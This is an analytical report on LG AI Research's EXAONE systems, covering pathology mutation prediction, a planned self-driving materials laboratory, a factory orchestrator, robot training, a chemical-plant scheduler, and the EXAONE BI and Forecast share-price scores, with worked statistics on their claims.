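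EXAONE Path, the institute's pathology model, predicts genetic features from images. A mutation can change how tumour cells look and are arranged, sometimes too subtly for a pathologist to notice, and a network can learn these patterns from images of tumours whose mutations are known. LG had begun related work with the Jackson Laboratory, an American genetics institute. LG's *‘알츠하이머’ 비밀 풀어낼 AI 만든다* (2024) describes a plan to train EXAONE on the laboratory's tumour images and genetic data so that it could suggest treatment options to doctors.

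In July 2025 LG said that EXAONE Path 2.0 could cut diagnosis time from two weeks to less than a minute, according to Financial News' *New Drug Development·AI Robots… LG 'Exaone Ecosystem' Outshines Meta* (2025). The shorter time covers only the software's analysis of an image. Doctors still have to take the tissue and prepare the slide, and may need to confirm the result.

NGeneBio, a Korean diagnostics company, was the first to build a product on EXAONE Path 2.0. In January 2026 it took an exclusive licence for the part of the model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that doctors test to choose drugs for the most common type of lung cancer. NGeneBio's software identifies patients who probably have a mutation. The laboratory still tests these patients with PCR, a quick genetic test, and can sequence their genes in more detail if necessary. NGeneBio has started a clinical trial of the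 software and is collecting evidence for regulatory approval.

The laboratory test protects patients whom the software wrongly flags, but not those it misses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have an EGFR mutation and the software finds 90% of them. If only flagged patients got a genetic test, the 30 it missed might never receive a drug that could help them. If the software were used only to decide who gets tested first, it would save time for most patients with a mutation without denying anyone the test.

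The Vanderbilt agent has a harder job because it uses its genetic prediction to propose a treatment, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. LG has not published how often the agent's gene predictions match laboratory results or how often cancer specialists agree with its proposals. A fair first test would be to run it on data from past patients and compare its proposals with what their doctors chose and how the patients fared.

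## Plans for a laboratory and factories run by AI

EXAONE Discovery can screen hundreds of thousands of substances in a day, but people still have to make and test the ones it recommends. LG wants robots to take over much of that work in an autonomous laboratory, where AI would also choose the experiments. It also wants AI to coordinate robots, inspection equipment and production lines in factories. Only the laboratory has a starting date.

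### Whether the laboratory has started

According to 김, LG said at the launch that the laboratory would start running at the end of 2026 and search for new materials around the clock. 황, writing on the same day as 김, calls autonomous experiments a long-term plan. Both accounts could be right if LG automates a few steps this winter and adds the rest later. As of 5 December, LG does not appear to have announced a start.

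In September 2020, LG announced a consortium with the University of Toronto, McMaster University and the French energy company Total to develop catalysts and optical materials with AI. The plans already included an automated platform for experiments.

Interest among materials scientists has grown since then. Machine learning and laboratory automation took up about 4% of the sessions at the Materials Research Society's autumn meeting in 2020 and about 9% in 2023, according to Changyoung Park's *Trends in the Use of AI in Materials Science* (2024) on LG AI Research's site. By July 2026, laboratories run by AI were a main theme at Nano Korea, a nanotechnology exhibition near Seoul where Ju Li of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave a keynote, according to *AI가 실험 설계하고 로봇이 수행…나노 연구 '자율실험' 시대로* by another reporter named 김 (2026).

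### How the experiment loop would work

Researchers often call such a place a self-driving laboratory. In a search for a cooling fluid, LG's version would work roughly like this:

1. A model predicts how each candidate fluid would perform and whether its synthesis would succeed, then picks the next few to make.
2. Robot arms and automated equipment mix the ingredients, heat them and collect the product.
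3. Instruments measure properties such as thickness and electrical conductivity.
4. The model retrains on the measurements and picks the next experiments.

Unlike EXAONE Tabular, this model would update its parameters as new data arrived. Park Je-seop of LG Chem said that each round would widen the range of chemistry the model can handle.

Robots could also work more hours. A laboratory with a 40-hour week is idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours, so running day and night could allow up to four times as many experiments on the same equipment. The gain would be smaller where machines already run overnight.

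Even at that pace, robots could make only a small fraction of the substances that Discovery can screen, so the choice of experiments matters more than the robots' speed.

### Testing promising candidates or unfamiliar ones

LG wants the laboratory to test both promising molecules and little-known ones. Suppose the best cooling fluid so far has a performance score of 8.0, and the laboratory has time to make one of three new candidates. Fluid A is a slight variation on the current best, B belongs to a family that chemists have tested a few times, and C is unlike anything in the data.

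The table first uses the rule described earlier for Discovery, which adds κ times the uncertainty to the predicted score. The last two columns are calculated assuming that each fluid's possible results follow a bell curve.

| Fluid | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Total at κ = 0 | Total at κ = 1 | Total at κ = 2 | Chance of beating 8.0 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 84% | 0.22 |
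| B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 37% | 0.38 |
| C | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 16% | 0.25 |

The laboratory makes A when κ is 0, B when κ is 1, and C when κ is 2. Someone at the laboratory would have to choose κ.

Another common rule avoids κ by calculating the expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, result − best so far)

A result below 8.0 counts as zero gain because the laboratory can keep using its old fluid. A will probably beat the old fluid by a little. B probably won't beat it, but could do so by a lot, which gives B the largest average gain of the three. C has the second-largest average gain, even though the model predicts a poor result for it.

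Suppose the robots make B and it scores 6.8. The model then lowers its predictions for similar fluids and reduces their uncertainty, so the next choice may be A or C. If B had scored 9.1, the laboratory would next test fluids similar to B.

All of this depends on the model estimating its uncertainty accurately. If it had wrongly given C an uncertainty of 0.5, C's expected improvement would be almost zero and its total at κ = 2 would be only 6.0. The laboratory would not make C, so it would have no result to correct the mistake. LG has not published any test of whether its model's uncertainties are realistic.

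### Safeguards in the laboratory

LG plans two checks before each experiment, one for chemical hazards and one for the equipment's temperature and pressure limits. The equipment check is more dependable because it compares a planned setting with a known number. If a reactor is safe up to 200 °C, the software can reject a recipe that calls for 220 °C. But a recipe at 180 °C would pass, and the reaction might then release enough heat to bring the mixture to 230 °C. The reactor therefore also needs a sensor and a cut-off that work during the experiment, whatever the AI predicted.

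Hazard prediction is weaker because the model behind it was trained on known chemicals. The laboratory will sometimes choose a substance because the model has little data on it, which is also when the hazard prediction is likely to be least reliable. Starting with very small amounts of unfamiliar substances would be sensible, but LG has not said whether its laboratory will do this.

Park said that a good model is not enough, and 김 lists what else he thinks an industrial laboratory needs:

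- **Reproducible data.** If the same fluid scores 8.0 on Monday and 7.4 on Thursday, the model cannot learn much from A's predicted lead of 0.2.
- **Linked equipment and systems.** A result has to reach the model along with the exact recipe and conditions that produced it.
- **Safety standards for dangerous substances.**
- **Records of exceptions.** If a blocked tube ruins a batch and the software records only a low score, the model will learn to avoid what may be a good family of fluids.

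His last condition is that researchers keep the final decision and set the direction of the work. Lim Jong-gu, who leads a technology team at GS Caltex, emphasized the system itself more. He said such a laboratory is valuable because it digitizes the insight of skilled researchers, and that the ultimate aim is to build "research intelligence" as a system.

Park's last condition is hard to meet in a laboratory that runs all night unless researchers approve many experiments at once. A chemist could approve 30 experiments at 6 p.m., but the AI could not use the first result to change the rest without going beyond what she approved. She could instead approve a range of substances, quantities and temperatures and let the AI choose within it. The AI would then act alone on each experiment, but she would still decide what to search for. LG has not said which arrangement it plans.

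### The A-Lab and later results

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California is a useful comparison because its robots ran a similar loop and outside chemists then checked the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes how the robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. Software compared each X-ray pattern with the pattern predicted for the target compound.

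The group reported that the A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. The first set of recipes, which models had based on published syntheses, produced 35 of the 41. Learning from failed attempts added only six.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the products and concluded that none was a new material. One common problem was disorder. The predicted crystals had each metal in its own fixed positions, but in real crystals similar metals often share positions at random. Many of the products were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The ordered and disordered forms can look similar in an X-ray pattern, and the automatic analysis was not good enough to tell them apart.

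Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. This is a fair defence of the robots, but it does not support the claim of novelty.

The weak point was identifying what the robots had made. When a system retrains on its own results, a wrong identification also becomes training data. LG could have this problem with liquids too. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, have the same mass because they contain the same atoms, so a machine that only weighed the molecules could not tell them apart.

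Laboratories have since had clearer successes where a machine can measure the goal directly. In *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025), Ju Li's group at MIT tested more than 900 mixtures in about three months and found a fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Li called the system an assistant to researchers, not a replacement.

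In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a similar result in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. The language model designed experiments for an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The experiments cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The protein glows, so instruments could easily measure how much each mixture had made.

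Cooling fluids should suit this approach fairly well because instruments can measure their viscosity and conductivity in minutes, although it takes longer to determine whether a fluid will damage a server after five years.

### What the AI orchestrator would do

In LG's planned factory, a person sets the production goals and quality standards. According to 장, an "AI orchestrator" then works out the state of the whole plant, connects the robots, inspection equipment and production modules, and makes its own operating plan. Jo writes that LG will create it "eventually". LG has not given a date or named a factory where it would try the system first.

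In the camera factory, a manager might ask for 20,000 cameras by Friday. If EXAONE Tabular predicts more defects on one line on Wednesday, and the inspection system begins to find smears on lenses from that line, the orchestrator could move some of the work to another line, send a robot to fetch a different batch of glue, and request closer inspection of the cameras already made.

The manager's goals would have to be precise, because raising output can lower quality. Suppose a line can make 1,000 cameras an hour with 3% defective, or 900 an hour with 1% defective. The faster setting yields 970 good cameras an hour and the slower one 891, so an orchestrator that only maximised good cameras would choose the faster setting. But if inspection misses one defective camera in 20, the faster setting sends 1.5 defective cameras an hour to customers, compared with 0.45 for the slower one. A limit on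 defects reaching customers might therefore lead the orchestrator to choose the slower setting.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

LG AI Research is developing a robot foundation model to control the robots in such a factory. These models usually take camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and output the next movement. LG wants its model to adapt to new processes and jobs with little data. It has not announced a release date or published test results.

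LG Electronics, the group's appliance maker, already has a robot that hangs the top panels of washing machines on the moving hooks of a painting line, as 권 (2026) reports in *LG전자, 세탁기 공정에 피지컬 AI 적용*. People repeatedly did the job by operating the robot by remote control, and it learned the movements from them. The company uses a robot foundation model for this, but 권 does not say whether LG AI Research built it, so the robot is not evidence for the institute's own model.

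Jeong Dae-hwa, who heads production engineering at LG Electronics, said that automating a job with several steps used to cost hundreds of millions of won and now costs 60 to 70 million. Projects used to take months, and he wants a robot doing real work within a week.

The company first checks the robot's movements in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the workplace that it can build from camera footage in about an hour. This check should show that an arm would hit a pillar, but it is less likely to show that a wet panel would slip unless the engineers simulated wet panels.

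Small errors add up in jobs like these. If a task takes 20 movements and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only 82% of the time. Even if it completed the whole task 99% of the time, a line that hung 1,000 panels a day would leave ten for people to deal with. LG Electronics has not published the robot's success rate.

LG Electronics is trying to improve its robots mainly by collecting more practice data. Its data factory in southern Seoul has copies of homes and of its washing-machine plant in Tennessee, where robots repeat tasks under varying conditions. Software from the chip company NVIDIA then creates simulated variations. The company plans to have 100,000 hours of real and simulated data by the end of 2026 and about 500,000 by the end of 2027, according to 황 (2026), in *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보*.

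On 3 December LG Electronics and the South Korean industry ministry said they would open the site to start-ups and universities. 안 (2026) reports in *"로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동* that the two are to produce 60,000 hours of movement data together and release it free.

The totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the hours are real and how many are simulated. Three hundred robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 real hours in 17 days. Simulation could produce far more hours, but their value is uncertain. As 황 points out, how accurately and reliably the trained robots work matters most.

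### Preventing robot accidents

김 reports that LG AI Research is also researching its own safety algorithm to prevent accidents. It has not explained how the algorithm would work or which kinds of accidents it would prevent.

Factories already have a simpler method of keeping people safe, which is to keep robots far enough away from them. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs half a second to stop, it may travel up to 0.5 metres in that time. A person walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.8 metres. The robot therefore has to begin braking while the person is at least 1.3 metres away.

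This calculation doesn't require the robot to recognize what the person is doing. A learned algorithm could supplement it, for example by detecting that someone is about to step out from behind a machine, but would be a poor replacement because it could fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the model that moves the arm.

### The chemical plant at Daesan

At the launch, LG AI Research listed autonomous operation of large chemical plants among the uses for AI it had already found with LG's affiliates, according to 황. The best-documented case is the scheduler at the Daesan plant where LG Chem breaks naphtha, a light oil product, into ingredients for plastics.

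Tankers deliver naphtha of varying composition to a naphtha cracking center, which unloads it into tanks, blends it and feeds the blend to furnaces. Hong, Yoon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Naphtha Cracking Center Scheduling Optimization using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that experts traditionally planned these steps by hand, even though the chemical reactions are hard to predict.

LG trained the scheduler by reinforcement learning, as it did Omni-Inspect's labelling model. Here the score, called the reward, might be:

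reward = value of products − cost of naphtha and energy − penalties for breaking limits

In a multi-agent system, several programs share the work. One agent might choose a tank for each delivery, another the blend, and another the feed to each furnace. If the first agent fills a tank with the wrong mixture, the others have fewer good options, so the agents have to learn to cooperate. The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Papers Gain Recognition at Prestigious Conference* says the institute used actual operating data from Daesan to train such agents.

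The agents also act at different times, because unloading a ship takes much longer than changing the feed to a furnace. Yoon (2024) reports in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Application* that LG presented a second paper on that problem at the same 2024 conference. Its method uses a "centralized critic", typically a network that receives information from all the agents during training and estimates how each one's actions affect the whole. This method is the closest thing LG has described to a working predecessor of the orchestrator.

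The project began in April 2022, and the team thought that even a 0.1% improvement would be significant, as team member Sunghoon Hong recalls in *Won LG Awards 2025 Customer Satisfaction Award*. The project raised production efficiency by 3%, according to *Professor Youngchul Sung's Lab's PhD Student Jeonghye Kim Contributes to Industrial Site*, from the South Korean science university KAIST. Kim had worked on the team as an intern.

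If "efficiency" means output from the same amount of naphtha, a 3% gain would add 30,000 tonnes a year at a plant making a million tonnes. At an assumed price of 1 million won a tonne, that would be worth 30 billion won, which fits LG's claim that its projects save tens of billions of won each. It is unclear whether the 3% applies to the whole plant or only to periods when planners followed the AI's schedule.

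The system proposed plans for people to review, and they made little use of it at first, so "autonomous operation" seems too strong a term for it. Use may have grown since, and LG may have more automated plants elsewhere, but LG has not published an account of a plant where AI changes furnace settings without a person's approval.

The table shows how far each part had got by early December 2026.

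| Part | Position | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Daesan scheduler | Deployed | – |
| LG Electronics' panel-hanging robot | Working; success rate unpublished | – |
| LG Electronics' data factory | Partly running in early November | Full operation by the end of 2026 |
| Autonomous laboratory | No start announced | End of 2026 |
| LG AI Research's robot foundation model | In development | None |
| Robot safety algorithm | In research | None |
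| AI orchestrator | Aim | None |

### When a wrong prediction moves a machine

A wrong recommendation does little harm if an engineer rejects it, but if the system acts on it without approval, the harm depends on how long the mistake lasts. For example, if the orchestrator lowers the glue temperature and test results take two hours to arrive, a line making 1,000 cameras an hour will have made 2,000 at the wrong setting before the first result.

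A factory can limit the damage without asking a person to approve every change. It could make 50 cameras at the new temperature, return to the old one, and wait for the test results. It could also let the orchestrator set the temperature only between 58 and 62 °C. Both limits work even if the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

The system's actions also change the data it learns from. If the orchestrator always keeps the glue at 58 °C, the records will soon include no recent data on cameras made at 60 °C. After a change of lens, 60 °C might be better, but Tabular would have no examples from which to learn this. The laboratory deals with this problem by deliberately testing unfamiliar candidates. A factory can experiment less freely because each experiment may spoil products a customer has ordered.

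Checking the predictions also becomes harder. If the orchestrator predicts a fault, changes the setting and no fault follows, either the change prevented the fault or the prediction was wrong. Operators can test the predictions by occasionally leaving the setting alone when the predicted fault would cost little.

### Stopping the system and taking responsibility

LG has said that people will set the factory's goals, and in its published inspection pipeline a person approves each new network. The company has not said who could stop the orchestrator or what the machines would do once it was stopped.

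Stopping a whole plant is harder than stopping a robot arm. When an operator switches off the orchestrator, robots may be carrying trays and glue may be half cured, so each machine needs a safe way to finish its job or hold still. A chemical furnace may need a gradual shutdown, since cutting the flow suddenly could be more dangerous than letting it run. Workers would also need to be able to run the plant themselves, which gets harder if the orchestrator has run it for two years.

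LG has also not said who would be responsible for an accident. The model's developer, the firm that installed it, the factory's owner and the manager who set the goals could all have contributed. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act partly settles the question, because it can make company executives criminally liable for a worker's death if they neglected their safety duties. An executive could hardly meet those duties without knowing what the orchestrator can change.

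Investigators would need to know what the system predicted, which setting it changed, what limits applied and who had approved them. Park called for laboratories to keep records of exceptions, but a factory would need them at least as much.

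## EXAONE BI and EXAONE Forecast: explained financial predictions

EXAONE BI predicts how a company's share price will move over the next four weeks and writes an explanation of the prediction. According to 황, it grew out of software that LG companies used to forecast product demand and raw-material prices. The main product is the AI-Powered Equity Forecast Score (AEFS), a number from 1 to 100 with a short commentary. A score above 50 indicates a predicted rise, and a score below 50 indicates a predicted fall.

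The system scores about 8,000 companies listed in South Korea and the United States every day. For each company, it uses an average of about 20,000 news items, accounts, filings and reports. If these were all new and separate, it would have to process 160 million documents a day. The figure therefore probably includes years of stored material and counts some documents, such as central bank statements, once for each of thousands of companies.

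### How the agents divide the work

LG AI Research's *How AI Sees Through Companies* describes four main agents, each with a job title:

1. The AI Economist gathers news, company filings and economic data, and makes a four-week forecast.
2. The AI Analyst combines the forecast with other measures of the company, and looks for the main drivers and anything unusual.
3. The AI Decision-Maker weighs different scenarios and settles on one score.
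4. The AI Journalist writes the commentary.

The agents are supposed to choose information relevant to the company. A fire at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, for example, would be critical for Nvidia, which depends on TSMC's factories, but would have little immediate effect on Microsoft.

For US shares, the cycle starts when the market closes, and customers get the scores five hours before it reopens. On an ordinary weekday night, the system has twelve and a half hours to score about 5,000 companies, or about 400 an hour. LG says no person takes part, and at that pace nobody could check more than a sample.

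Asia Business Daily's *LSEG Launches Data Products Powered by Exaone-BI* gives the agents a different order, with the AI Journalist collecting the data first, the Analyst then writing the report, and the Decision-Maker producing the score last. The order affects how far a reader can trust the commentary, because reasons written before the score can influence it, while commentary written afterwards may be a plausible justification for a score the system has already chosen.

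### What each customer receives

The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which runs the exchange and sells financial data, offers the scores for about 5,000 US shares. LG and LSEG held a launch event in London on 19 September 2025, although LG dates the official launch to 2026. LSEG's customers receive the scores and commentaries as data files they can feed into their own models.

김 writes that LG introduced the Korean service with Koscom on 7 July 2026, but LG AI Research says the two signed a memorandum of understanding that day to develop and provide one. Koscom supplies trading data, company disclosures and Korean economic indicators. According to 황, LG supplies the predictions, and the two plan to sell scores for about 2,500 Korean shares through Koscom's customer network and LSEG. By September LG was analysing Korean companies every day, but it is unclear how many outside customers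 were receiving the results.

Hwang also names the National Pension Service, which manages South Korea's public pension fund, as a major customer. LG has described only one project for the service, a pilot of a different product, EXAONE Data Foundry, which generates data for training specialised AI models. The pilot produced more than 10,000 records a day, according to LG AI Research. There is no public evidence that the fund uses AEFS to choose investments.

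Under a fourth agreement, made in April 2026, LG, LSEG and the Korean broker Kiwoom Securities plan to put the scores and simple explanations on Kiwoom's trading platform for retail investors, and to develop AI wealth management later, according to UPI's *LG joins with London Stock Exchange Group to develop AI services*.

At the Talk Concert on 14 September 2026, LG presented EXAONE BI as an aid for analysing information rather than making investment decisions, according to 김. Hwayoung Lee had said in July that investment decisions stay with people, according to the headline of 이데일리's *AI 애널리스트 4명이 매일 8000개 기업 분석…투자 판단은 사람이* (2026). Lee Dong-hyun, a manager at Koscom, thought the main value of financial AI was that it quickly pulls scattered information together.

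*AI-Powered Equity Forecast Score*, LSEG's fact sheet for investors, makes a bolder claim, advertising "strong alpha generation", meaning returns above the market's. A customer who buys the score for that reason will want to trade on it. On the autonomy scale used for LG's factory systems, AEFS predicts and comes close to recommending, but the customer decides whether to buy or sell.

### EXAONE Forecast, the time-series model

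A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as a shop's daily sales. EXAONE Forecast predicts the values that come next. Like EXAONE Tabular, it is a foundation model that works without training on the company's own data, an approach forecasters call zero-shot.

LG has not published the model's design, but Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe methods that are common in the field. Their software first puts every series on a similar scale:

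x_scaled = arcsinh((x − mean) / standard deviation)

The arcsinh function leaves small values almost unchanged and shrinks extreme ones, so a single day of panic buying does not dominate the series. The software then cuts the series into patches of 32 values. A transformer processes the patches in order and predicts the next one as a set of quantiles, the format that EXAONE Tabular also uses.

EXAONE Forecast learned from simulated series. A simple simulator might use

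value = starting level + trend × time + weekly pattern + random noise

and then add a sudden jump or a change of trend. The model sees the first part of each series and has to predict the rest. After enough of them, it can recognise a weekly pattern or a fading trend in a series from an unfamiliar business.

Training on simulated data also makes the later test fairer. Public data gets copied from one collection to another, so the training data for a model trained on real series may include the test data. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) takes the same approach and uses real series only for testing.

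LG's figure of two trillion simulated series is hard to believe. At 100 values each, the series would contain 200 trillion values, whereas Quinlan and colleagues trained on about 12 billion patches, or roughly 0.4 trillion values. LG's two trillion may therefore be the number of individual values, which would still be a large amount of data.

### First place on GIFT-Eval

On 7 August 2026, LG announced that EXAONE Forecast ranked first among zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. Researchers at Salesforce and the National University of Singapore built the benchmark from 23 datasets containing 144,000 time series from seven fields (*GIFT-Eval*, 2024). It has 97 tasks because the same dataset can be used at several frequencies, such as hourly and daily, and for short, medium and long forecasts.

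Each task compares the model with a seasonal naive forecast, which simply repeats the last cycle:

relative error = model's error / error of the seasonal naive forecast

Suppose a shop sold 100 cakes last Monday and 110 this Monday. The naive forecast for this Monday was 100, an error of 10. A model that predicted 106 had an error of 4, so its relative error is 0.4. The benchmark combines the 97 results with a geometric mean, so halving the error on one task cancels out doubling it on another. It does this for both MASE, which measures the error of a single best guess, and CRPS, which scores the whole predicted range.

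LG's announcement gave the rank but no score, so the size of its lead is unknown. A small lead could be due to chance. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compared a new model with three of the strongest zero-shot models and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the differences. The new model's MASE was 1.3% worse than that of Amazon's Chronos-2, with an interval from 1.3% better to 4.1% worse. It was 0.3% worse than that of Google's TimesFM-2.5, with an interval from 2.3% better to 3.2% worse. The benchmark could not show whether the new model was better or worse than either of these two, even though a leaderboard would give each its own place.

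LG does not appear to have announced a later ranking. First place in August may not have lasted until December, since EXAONE Tabular fell to tenth on its own leaderboard in under three months.

The model also came second in an "agentic" category. Asia Business Daily's *LG's 'EXAONE' Tops Global Industry-Specialized AI* says this category measures the ability to automate work. GIFT-Eval tests only forecasts, so the category more likely covers systems in which agents choose or combine forecasting models.

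### Why share prices are different

Electricity use, road traffic and cake sales follow regular patterns because people get up, travel and shop at similar times each week, and they keep doing so even when someone predicts it. If investors could see that a share always rose on Mondays, they would buy it on Friday, and the Monday rise would disappear. Most patterns that a general forecasting model could find in past prices are therefore already gone or too small to cover trading costs.

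The remaining predictability is tiny by GIFT-Eval's standards. Suppose a share's four-week return has a standard deviation of 10%, and a forecaster gets the direction right 52% of the time. If returns follow a bell curve, that hit rate corresponds to an expected move of only 0.5% up or down. The forecaster's average error would be about 0.1% smaller than the error from always predicting no change, for a relative error of 0.999. An investor who could repeat this across thousands of shares might make money, but the benchmark cannot reliably detect differences ten times as large.

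The GIFT-Eval result is more relevant to LG's other uses of the model. The Investor reports that LG AI Research already uses it for two affiliates, predicting demand for LG Electronics' products and the prices of the raw materials that LG Energy Solution needs. Demand for air conditioners has a strong yearly cycle, but raw-material prices are more like share prices, since traders try to anticipate them too.

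A share forecast also depends on news, which this kind of model doesn't normally take as input. In EXAONE BI, other agents have to turn text into information useful for the forecast. The ranking does not test that step.

### How much evidence a hit rate needs

The simplest test of AEFS is its hit rate, the share of forecasts that get the direction right. Someone who guesses with a coin will be right about half the time, but not exactly half. The usual size of the deviation, called the standard error, is

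standard error = 0.5 / √n

where n is the number of independent forecasts. With 100 forecasts it is 5 percentage points, so a hit rate of 52% would be unremarkable. A common rule is to take a result seriously when it is at least two standard errors from chance. For 52%, the standard error has to be 1 point or less, which takes 2,500 forecasts.

AEFS makes more than three times that many forecasts in a day, but they are not independent. If interest rates rise unexpectedly, thousands of shares fall together, and a system that gave most of them high scores will be wrong thousands of times for the same reason. Forecasts made on consecutive days also overlap, because the four weeks covered by Tuesday's forecast include all but about a day of the four weeks covered by Monday's.

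A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If m forecasts cover the same period and the correlation between their results is ρ, they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The table applies it to an invented case with 300 high-scoring shares in each of 52 separate four-week periods, which is four years. It then asks how impressive a hit rate of 57% would be.

| Correlation | Equivalent independent forecasts | Standard error (points) | Distance of 57% from chance (standard errors) |
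|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,600 | 0.4 | 17.5 |
| 0.02 | 2,235 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 505 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 172 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The same 57% is overwhelming evidence in the first row and inconclusive in the last. Adding companies barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.1, forecasts for 8,000 shares in one period provide only about as much evidence as ten independent forecasts. Collecting the equivalent of 2,500 independent forecasts would take around 20 years.

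Scoring each share against the market or its industry is a faster way to learn, because taking out the market's movement removes much of the correlation between shares. If the market falls 8% and a high-scoring share falls 3%, the forecast was useful even though the direction was wrong.

### LG's own tests

LG tested AEFS on the period from January 2021 to December 2024. Shares with scores from 81 to 100 rose 57% of the time and returned an average of 3.1% over 20 days. Shares with scores from 1 to 20 fell 59% of the time and lost an average of 4.0%. LG AI Research does not give the number of forecasts in each group.

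Good results for both high and low scores are encouraging, because a rising market would help the high scores but hurt the low ones. But LG compares the results with a coin toss, and 50% is not the right baseline for every share. Large, profitable companies rise in more than half of four-week periods, while small loss-making ones often fall in more than half. A rule that scored every large company 90 and every struggling small one 10 could therefore be right more than half the time for both groups without predicting anything about a particular month.

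LG's two published examples fit that pattern. Palantir, a large software company, scored 92 and its shares rose, while Kezar Life Sciences, a small drug developer, scored 12 and its shares fell. Two correct predictions out of thousands of companies are not evidence in themselves. LG checked whether the scores merely copied known signals such as volatility and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep rising), and found low correlations. Comparing companies of similar size and profitability would address the objection more directly.

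The average returns are also surprisingly high. An investor who earned 3.1% every 20 trading days for four years would turn $100 into about $460. Yet LG's portfolio based on the scores beat the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, by only a little over 35 percentage points in total from 2020 to 2024. Both figures can be correct, for example if the average depends on a few very large gains or if most of the high scores came in good months, but together they suggest that an investor could not have earned the 3.1% in practice.

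All of these results are backtests, because they come from before customers could buy the scores. LG unveiled its first EXAONE model in December 2021, so if the present chain of agents produced the scores, LG must have calculated at least the early ones retrospectively. This creates a problem specific to language models, whose training text may include the outcomes they are asked to predict. If a company collapsed in 2022, a model trained on text from 2024 may use that information even when LG asks it to analyse the company using only documents from 2021. LG does not explain how it prevented this.

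The tests also predate the announcement of EXAONE Forecast, so they evaluated whatever forecasting models EXAONE BI used then. LG has not published a comparison of the scores before and after the change.

### The 2025 portfolio

LSEG more recently reported that a portfolio holding the 20 highest-scoring shares in equal amounts, and replacing them each month, gained 36.92% in 2025, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, gained 16.36%. The service's launch event was in September 2025, so at least the first eight months of that period were before the launch.

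Luck can strongly affect the return of a portfolio of only 20 shares. If each share's volatility, excluding market movements, is 50% a year, a random selection of 20 would typically finish about 11 percentage points above or below the index. It would beat the index by 20 points or more about 3% of the time. For smaller, more volatile companies, at 80% a year, that chance would be about 13%. LSEG does not report results for portfolios of the top 50 or top 100 shares, which luck would have affected less.

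LSEG calls the result illustrative and leaves out fees and trading costs. If 80% of the portfolio changes each month and each purchase or sale costs 0.25% of its value, trading costs come to about 5% a year, which leaves most of the 20-point lead. For tiny companies that few people trade, each purchase or sale could easily cost 1%. Trading costs would then be about 19% a year, nearly the whole lead.

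A complete, dated record of the scores since the launch would settle the matter. Neither LG nor LSEG appears to have published one. They could release each day's scores a few months late at little cost, because the four-week forecasts would no longer be worth paying for by then.

### The fund LG built with Qraft

LG also uses its forecasting in the LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF, which it built with Qraft, a Korean company that makes AI investment products. The fund trades in New York under the symbol LQAI. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a collection of investments and trades like a share, so its results are public and include its costs.

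LG says AI does everything without human intervention, from choosing the shares to writing a report on the changes made every four weeks. However, an analyst's description in ETF Database's *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF* mentions oversight by the fund's adviser. The fund holds shares in 100 large companies.

LG reported that the fund beat SPY by six percentage points over a year, apparently the year to August 2025. According to ETF Database, its one-year return was 31.46% as of about July 2026, against an average of 15.88% for similar funds. Micron and Sandisk, which both make memory chips, were 11% of its holdings at that time, so a single industry may have contributed a lot to that return.

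On 26 October, ETF Central's *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF* listed a one-year return of 11.53%, down 20 points, mainly because the one-year window no longer included a strong stretch in 2025. The fund's gain for 2026 had slipped only slightly since the summer, from 18.62% to 17.15%. By late November, Trackinsight's *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF* listed the 2026 gain at 9.77%. The fund could be called a great success or ordinary, depending on the date.

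The fund has attracted little money. It had about $2 million in October, after outflows of $1 million during the year. At that size, its annual fee of 0.75% would bring in about $15,000. Morningstar's *LG QRAFT AI-Powered U.S. Large Cap Core ETF* gives it a Neutral rating, which comes from a statistical model and means there is no clear expectation that the fund will do better or worse than its peers.

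The LQAI fund is an indirect test of AEFS. It picks only from large companies and, according to ETF Database, balances well-known factors such as value and momentum, whereas LG promotes AEFS as largely independent of such factors. A good or bad year for the fund would not settle whether a score of 92 means anything.

### Whether the commentary explains the score

Lim Woo-hyung has said that in financial markets, explaining a forecast matters as much as making an accurate one. LG sees the commentary as the service's main advantage. Todd Hartman of LSEG said at the London launch in 2025 that it addresses the "black box" problem, in which users get a prediction without an explanation.

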